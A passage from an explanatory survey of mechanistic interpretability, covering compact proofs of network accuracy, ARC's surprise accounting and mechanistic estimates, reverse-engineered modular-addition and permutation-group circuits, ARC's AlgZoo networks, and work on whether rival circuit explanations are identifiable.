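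A short proof of a tight bound is a sign of understanding because it has to skip cases, which is safe only if one knows how the network handles them. For example, someone who knows that the adder uses a and b only through their sum S can check one case for each value of S instead of one for each pair. Where the explanation leaves a value unspecified, the proof must assume the worst possible one, so omissions lower the bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together and works on explanations from any source.

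Gross and colleagues tried this on *max-of-K*, the task of finding the largest of K numbers. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This makes about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to into the output. From this explanation they devised 102 proof strategies, including these four:

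| What the proof uses | Operations | Quantities left open | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| The network splits into three separate paths | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Attention also rises steadily with the size of a number, and some quantities barely vary | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the fact that some quantities barely vary | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

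Splitting the network into paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the bound by less than five percentage points. The split helped because of how attention averages its inputs. If the network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The last two proofs are about equally long, but the extra piece of knowledge doubled the bound. Some proofs also treated attention as depending only on the size of each number. In these proofs, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted this description more closely, although in the clearest case the fit explained only 41% of the variation.

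The bound falls in the shorter proofs because small approximation errors accumulate. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1 at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in size, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can show that the errors do not all have the same sign. When the errors pass through several matrices, the worst case grows by multiplication.

This happened in the max-of-K networks, where attention depends on the product of four matrices. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of the product. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross reported that in one network, the entries in any row of the remainder differed by at most 1.85. A bound on this difference calculated from the remainders of the four separate matrices was about 43, and one that took less computation was about 2,700. When the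 error bound is orders of magnitude too large, the proof gives no useful information about the network's accuracy.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors fail to accumulate. If so, compact proofs are too strict a test of completeness, because researchers could find every mechanism in a network and still have no short proof. Their experiments also used a toy task, and the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

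### Counting what remains surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that provable guarantees will ever be practical for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to that of proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Nobody has proved this, but a tenth is the sensible estimate for anyone who knows of no pattern in the digits. ARC proposes that researchers explain networks in a similar way, by describing all the structure they can find, treating the rest as random, and revising the explanation if they find more. For a max-of-K network, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

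Without a proof, researchers need another way to grade an explanation. *Surprise accounting* counts, in bits, what an explanation takes for granted plus what it leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight on-off inputs.

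| What the explanation includes | Taken for granted | Left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so once the researcher knows that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, and at first this reduces the surprise by barely more than 15 bits. Together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, however, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and nothing remains to explain.

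ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Choosing the best of 1,024 random candidates, for example, takes 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The circuit's designer chose one half at random, made the other half its negation and joined them with an OR gate, which fixed 23 two-way choices. These 23 bits of optimisation match the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The criterion for full understanding is therefore that the total surprise should be no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model.

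A very long explanation can meet the criterion. If a network has memorised arbitrary facts, like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, a lookup table may have the lowest possible total, and ARC would then accept it. The criterion is harder to apply to a trained network than to the circuit, because training does not pick from a list of candidates that anyone can count. ARC expects researchers will have to build the explanation alongside training to keep track of the optimisation.

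### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC also judges explanations by what they help researchers predict. ARC's *Competing with sampling* concerns *mechanistic estimates*, which researchers deduce from a network's weights instead of from sampled runs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. The sampling estimate would be 1. With 2ⁿ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs resemble those 100. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the output is always 1.

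Such estimates could help with rare behaviour. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If a researcher knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

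The estimate is only as reliable as the claim that the three conditions are independent. If a single password triggered all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A heuristic explanation therefore does not rule out structure that nobody has found.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do about as well as sampling. Averaging N sampled runs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the outputs. According to the principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the architecture's weights has an explanation at most about as long as the weights. Given this explanation and roughly the time needed for N runs, the estimator's squared error should be no greater than Var/N.

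In this form the principle is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC therefore adds a randomly chosen question, c, to the network's input, and requires the estimator to do well on average over all such questions:

average of (estimate for c − true average for c)² ≤ average of Var(c) / N

The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks have too little structure for an estimator to do much better. ARC expects much better results for trained networks, which have a lot of structure. A second version of the principle also requires an algorithm that can find the explanation in about the time training takes. In 2025, ARC reported algorithms for some random problems, including wide networks with random weights, and described partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

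An explanation that met this standard might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC says it is aiming for "full, algorithmic understanding" rather than the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. Meeting the standard would show that an algorithm could use the explanation to answer typical questions about the network's average behaviour, but not that any person understood the network.

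### Which tests the computational trace passes

A computational trace of every possible input leaves nothing out. How it scores depends on whether a test takes length into account:

| Test | What a pass certifies | Does the trace pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | The simple model and the network respond alike to matching interventions | Yes, with the network as its own model |
| Causal scrubbing | Average performance does not depend on anything the explanation leaves out | Yes, because it leaves nothing out |
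| Compact proof | The accuracy over all inputs is at least b, and the proof is short | Only in part; b is exact but the proof is as long as possible |
| Surprise accounting | No better explanation is to be expected | No, if the network has structure; for ARC's circuit it scores 256 bits instead of 23 |
| Competing with sampling | An algorithm can predict average behaviour at least as well as by sampling | No; each run gives information about only one input |

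Gross calls the trace "100% faithful" but useless for many applications, and argues that tests such as patching and causal scrubbing don't measure how much mechanistic detail an explanation gives. This matters most if researchers automate the search for explanations, because a program that optimized only for faithfulness could return a copy of the network. Tracing every input is also rarely possible. The max-of-K networks had about 17 million possible inputs because they compared only four numbers, but with ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸.

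## Has any trained network been completely explained?

Several research groups have claimed to have completely reverse-engineered a trained network. The networks are all small, and most of them do arithmetic or a similar task in which an exact rule determines the right answer. Later work has found gaps in most of these explanations, usually by applying a test that the original researchers had not used.

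### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly began to get the rest right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*.

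Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then takes three steps:

1. It converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

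The right answer scores 1, the highest possible, because whole turns of the circle make no difference. But with only one value of k, or *frequency*, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score only 1.4.

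The evidence came from the weights, the activations and ablations. The weights that encode the input numbers contain strong waves at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. The formula in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry those frequencies from the MLP layer to the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

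They also used the explanation to track training. At each stage they measured the loss with only the five final frequencies in the output, and again with those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit grew steadily, although performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised answers disappeared.

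Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Barez and colleagues report that an account of this kind correctly predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. The two loss measures, however, depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and researchers could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

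### The clock and the pizza

A small change to the architecture produces a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm above the *clock*. The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which attention makes possible. Zhong, Liu and colleagues also trained networks with fixed attention, and these networks instead average the positions of the two numbers on the circle.

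These networks used an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues named *pizza*. On a clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which passes halfway between 12 and 1 and halfway between 6 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint, much like telling which slice of a pizza a topping is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

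The pizza's scores are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The clock's scores lack this factor, so a researcher can distinguish the two algorithms by checking whether the right answer's score depends on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in a fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. With one circle, the network was right on only 33% of pairs. With three it was right on 91%, because the circles fail on different pairs.

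Networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as their attention was strengthened, at a point that depended on their width. Many networks used neither in a recognisable form. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. The rest placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

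Later work looked for something the different networks have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. On this view, each frequency roughly narrows down the answer, and the frequencies together identify it.

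### How the neurons double an angle

Both explanations described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. In a pizza network, the midpoint's direction gives half the angle of the sum, and the layer has to double it. Zhong and colleagues had run every input to check that the layer does this, but had not explained how.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found out how it works. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by 2φ. Write s for w(a + b), and leave aside the midpoint's distance from the centre. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread angles, their contributions would add up to

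∫ max(0, cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − wc)

with φ running over a full turn. This is the score the network needs. The real network has 512 neurons divided among four frequencies, so each neuron acts like one of the rectangles that students draw to estimate the area under a curve.

Yip and colleagues ran every input and found that this estimate was off by 3% to 5%. From the weights alone, they could prove only an upper bound on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, because they had no efficient way to show how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The explanation also fit some of the 151 networks they trained better than others. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched.

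They also explained why the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance in the scores of a network thought to use the pizza method, while the pizza formula accounted for only 86%. Most of the network's neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. An explanation that stopped at 86% would have left out this second wave, which helps most when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza method is weakest.

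### Three explanations of shuffling

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which any two operations combine into a third. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a *group*. Another example is the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. A network trained on this group receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the clock to such tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In their explanation, the network converts each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In the network they studied most closely, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores, and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

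Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They said they had completely reverse engineered the network, but they described a different algorithm. In their explanation, a typical neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined shuffle moves a particular object to a particular place. There are 25 combinations of object and place, and knowing which ones occur is enough to identify the shuffle. They tested this explanation with interventions but still found it very hard to be confident in such conclusions, even about a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly.

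Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. In their own explanation, a circuit uses a small, symmetrical set of points that the shuffles only rearrange, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. It needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so at least 25 for these five. This explained why the networks in the earlier study learned one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another. The rarer set needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

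Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks. Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on the accuracy of every network. The new explanation gave a lower bound of nearly 100% for about half of them, in a third of the time it took to run every input, and 0% for most of the others. Many of these others did not fit the explanation. In some, for example, the circuit lacked neurons for certain pairs of points.

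Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the explanation in terms of objects and places could not fit. The results were in the same direction as before, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the explanation. A failed proof is not decisive either, because, as Wu and colleagues accept, an explanation can be partly right and still guarantee nothing.

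### Deriving the circuit from training

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) called it an open problem to find an equally good explanation of how training produces these algorithms. Two papers from 2026 solve much of this problem for modular addition in two-layer networks without attention.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output waves best aligned, usually wins. Each trained neuron therefore follows a single wave and gives only a noisy signal about the answer. Neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread angles, so their noise cancels, as individual errors do in a majority vote.

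This proof describes the weights as waves from the start, which assumes part of what a full derivation would have to explain. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, the right answer is always b shifted by a places round the circle. The waves are the patterns that every such shift changes only by a constant factor. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron therefore develops almost independently of the others.

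Suppose that u and v are the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights from the two inputs, and y is its strength in the weights to the output. If the waves are aligned,

du/dt = Cvy − λu

and the equations for v and y have the same form. Here λ is the weight decay and C is a constant. If all three strengths are equal to m, this becomes

dm/dt = m(Cm − λ)

The strength grows if it starts above λ/C and shrinks towards zero if it starts below, so weight decay sets a threshold. C is the same for every frequency, so the data favour none of them and the random starting weights determine which ones become dominant. This fits Yip and colleagues' finding that their networks' main frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values.

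Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on data in which 10% of the answers were wrong:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised all the training data, wrong answers included, and failed on new pairs |
| 0.0001 | Memorised the wrong answers but also got almost all new pairs right |
| 0.0005 | Ignored the wrong answers and learned to add |
| 0.001 | Failed to learn |

The work on modular addition has now probably come closest to the ideal of explaining a network's features, how they interact and how training produced them, but the explanation is still an approximation. Taken literally, the equation makes a winning frequency grow without limit, so it describes how the circuit starts but not how it settles. The theory by He and colleagues is mostly about neurons that square their input, although their experiments used ordinary ones. Neither derivation covers attention,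 which the clock algorithm relies on.

### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, intended as test cases for full understanding. ARC has worked longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks take in one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

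The smallest network that ARC discusses in this group has two hidden neurons and handles two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is easiest to understand through a version that ARC wrote by hand. The hidden neurons p and q start at 0, and each new number x changes them to

p′ = max(0, x − p + q)

q′ = max(0, −x + p − q)

At the end, the first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p. If the numbers are 5 and 3, p is 5 and q is 0 after the first step, and p is 0 and q is 2 after the second. The second position wins by 2 to −2, which is right because 3 is the smaller number. In general, the second position's score is the first number minus the second, so this version is always right.

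The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes differ. The second position's lead over the first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is always right if the appropriate coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so a₀ and a₁ would have to be exactly equal there for the network to always be right. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which slightly tilts the network's dividing line, and the network gives the wrong answer for inputs between that line and the true one. These make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to ARC's measured error rate.

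ARC graded this explanation by surprise accounting:

| What the explanation takes for granted | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 parameters is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation gives the error rate nearly exactly, so almost nothing remains unexplained. Under ARC's criterion, the network is fully understood if training needed at least 40 bits of optimisation to produce it. ARC finds this plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but it has not measured how many bits training needed.

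The method does not scale because it checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with sequence length. The next network has 32 parameters, handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and estimated the network's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, though with less confidence than the first.

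### Where the explanations stop

The third network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC decoded five of its neurons. One approximately holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or 0 if it is no larger. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two cases leaves out one particular number.

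Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for this task. In the sequence 3, 5, 4, leaving out 3 or 4 gives a maximum of 5, but leaving out 5 gives 4, the second-largest number. ARC wrote a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these maximums and is right 99% of the time.

Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the network's neurons to those in the handwritten network. ARC also did not work out how the small errors in its descriptions add up. It therefore could not use the weights to estimate the accuracy well, and it challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that a lucky guess about one copy is not enough.

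People who took up the challenge have got further. One found that four neurons mostly depend on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. Another found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, and that the angle it reaches encodes the position of the second-largest number. A correction about a quarter of the size separates that position from the position of the largest. These descriptions come largely from observing the network as it runs, whereas the challenge is to deduce its accuracy from the weights. None of them produced an estimate that matches sampling.

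Researchers have reverse-engineered a modular addition network with more than 200,000 parameters but struggle to explain one with 432. One reason is that modular addition has an unusually simple structure, so five frequencies account for most of what the larger network does. The other is that the two networks were judged by different standards. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the parts they had identified were necessary and sufficient for good performance, and did not try to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights. If an explanation required only some identified features and a plausible algorithm, the 432-parameter network might already count as largely understood.

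### Rebuilding a network by hand

A handwritten network that works proves that its algorithm can solve the task, and that whoever wrote it understands the algorithm well enough to build it. It does not show that the trained network uses the same algorithm. To show that, researchers need to match the parts of the two networks. ARC could do this for a network with 10 parameters but not for one with 432.

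*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gave a formula for weights that let a simple network perform modular addition, and described the result as complete interpretability. Yip and colleagues objected that the paper showed only that each neuron in the trained networks roughly followed a single frequency, which does not establish that the networks use the formula. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) makes the related point that constructing a solution does not show that training will arrive at it.

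A handwritten network can also fail to explain a trained one because it is more accurate. The 22-neuron handwritten network makes mistakes on about 1% of inputs and the trained network on 4.7%, so the trained network is wrong on at least about 3.7% of inputs where the handwritten one is right. An explanation of the trained network would have to account for those mistakes.

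## Could several explanations of one network be equally good?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often report finding "the circuit" for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, quote six papers that use this wording, but know of no circuit researchers who openly state the underlying assumption that there is only one circuit to find. The ideal of a complete explanation encourages this assumption, because if an explanation must name the actual causes, it seems that two explanations naming different causes cannot both be right.

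Suppose one team attributes a model's refusals to a feature that detects harmful requests, and another team attributes them to a feature that detects certain words. If both explanations pass every test on ordinary requests, neither team can claim to have found the reason for the refusals. The two explanations still make different predictions about a harmful request that avoids those words.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations are identifiable in this sense. They count two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and are judged by the same standards, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

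### 45,000 explanations of one network

They began with a network that, like the small two-input network, turns its output on when exactly one input is on. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for an exhaustive search.

Méloux and colleagues started one search from the network, running every possible sub-network on its own and finding 85 that always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each sub-network as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted their activations. Each sub-network had 536 such readings on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. The other search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms fitted the network, with 159 matches in total.

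Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a model trained on many tasks may have fewer explanations than a toy model. But the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

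There are so many explanations partly because the tests were lenient. A circuit only had to give the right outputs when run alone, so with redundant heads such as A and B, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B would both pass. A complete explanation would include both heads, so the two circuits are parts of one explanation rather than competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out.

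### Rivals that an experiment can separate

Two explanations can both be right if they describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. In the small network, one researcher might give the usual account, in which h₁ counts the inputs that are on and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. Another might say that h₁ shows whether *any* input is on, and that the output is on if h₁ shows that an input is on and h₂ doesn't show that both are. If an output above 0.5 counts as on, the second account correctly predicts the effect of copying either activation from any run into any other, but in less detail. For example, if a researcher inserts h₂ = 1 into a run with one input on, the first account predicts an output of −1, while the second predicts only that the output will be off.

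Other explanations differ only in their labels. In one of Méloux and colleagues' examples, two algorithms fit the same pair of neurons, but a neuron represents "both inputs are on" in one and "not both inputs are on" in the other. Swapping the names of a neuron's two states has no observable effect.

A third example contains a real conflict. In one circuit, a neuron P is on when the two inputs match, and a neuron Q is on unless both inputs are on. Two of the readings that passed agree about P and Q but disagree about how the output depends on them:

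| Situation | P | Q | Output if it means "P is off" | Output if it means "Q is on and P is off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input on | on | on | off | off |
| One input on | off | on | on | on |
| Both inputs on | on | off | off | off |
| Q copied from a run with both on into a run with one on | off | off | **on** | **off** |

No input turns P and Q off together, so ordinary runs cannot distinguish the two readings. The intervention in the last row can, and at least one reading must predict its result incorrectly. When rival explanations like these remain, the researcher has not yet done enough experiments. Similarly, two research groups published different algorithms for the networks that combine shuffles, and later tests exposed gaps in both.

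### Matching any algorithm to any network

An intervention can refute an explanation only if the researcher has fixed how activations translate into the steps of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with complete freedom to choose this translation, a researcher can match a network to any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

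- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some translation makes the network and the algorithm agree perfectly on every intervention that uses values from actual runs.

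The small network shows how this can happen with the false story that it checks for x₁ alone and then for x₂ alone. The theorem does not apply to the original network, because its activations are the same whichever single input is on. But if h₁ gives x₁ a weight of 1.01 instead of 1, then h₁ is 1.01 when only x₁ is on and 1 when only x₂ is on, and a translation can use this small difference to distinguish the two cases.

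The translation works like a lookup table. It gives each of the four inputs its own code for each check, which makes 16 combinations of codes. Four of these occur in ordinary runs, and the translation can map the other 12 to whatever activations give the desired output. For example, when a researcher copies the first check from a run with only x₁ on into a run with x₁ and x₂ both off, the false story predicts an output of 1. The translation can map this combination to h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, since 3 − 2 = 1. No input produces those activations, and the swap succeeds only because the translation was built to give the predicted output.

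Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such translations in practice. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items are alike. With linear translations, which only rotate or reflect the activations, the match with the expected algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate steps were harder to find there. With non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the network appeared to keep its intermediate steps depended on the kind of translation. The most complex translations also scored over 80% on an untrained network.

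The results were more extreme for the Pythia language models on the task of choosing the name that a sentence has not repeated. The proposed algorithm picks the answer using the order in which the names appear. Non-linear translations matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy on sentences that were not used for fitting. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the translation must have supplied much of the computation.

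However, the theorem shows only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone can learn it. Accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. The translations for the language models failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used for fitting.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis included many statistical tests and didn't correct for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

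*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. The classifier's success is a harder problem. It probably succeeds because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence.

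The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network. If B copies are tested, the evidence that the real network is different is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where a smaller p is stronger evidence. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In the trained BERT, classifiers for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they score significantly better than with random weights. Classifiers for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. A test for whether Pythia-160M encodes where places are on a map held up well in the last layers.

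This comparison would also have exposed the translations that scored 100% on untrained models, because no trained model can do better than that. But it cannot decide between two explanations of the same trained network. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which causal questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The score of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

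L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

As in Craver's account, researchers are free to choose the question, but once they have made all three choices, which explanation has the lowest error is an objective matter. If several explanations tie, researchers can either add interventions that distinguish them or allow fewer kinds of explanation.

### Asking explanations to generalise

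In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem's consequence. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition of computation, almost any physical object could count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some translation matches to it, because the translation would in principle let someone control the network through the algorithm, but they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much.

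Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more to demand of an explanation that only has to cover a fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment. But researchers nearly always want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training. Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of face pictures are alike. If she judges each pair and then compares the two judgements, she should also succeed with arrows in place of faces. If she is described as using a lookup table for faces, that description gives no reason to expect she will succeed with arrows. The translations that failed on unfamiliar names fall short in the same way.

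This reply seems right for anyone who wants a complete explanation in order to predict a model's behaviour. It also lets researchers choose between rival explanations by testing both on inputs that neither was fitted to. But it gives no way to know in advance which translations will generalise. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's steps should correspond to things "native" to how the network works, and that linear translations may be a reasonable approximation of this. They know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Circular features are not an exception, because a linear translation can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

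In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear translations improved roughly in step with the model's own ability, whereas the strongest non-linear ones were nearly perfect from the start. This favours restricting translations to linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task. Some restriction is still needed to say where a network represents something, because matching effects under intervention do not by themselves locate each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

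Preferring simpler explanations also helps, depending on how one measures simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one circuit, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Surprise accounting should be better at excluding lookup tables because it counts the translation as part of the explanation, so an explanation that needs an eight-layer network as its translation would be very long. Two short explanations could still be almost equal in length.

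### Counting equivalent explanations as one

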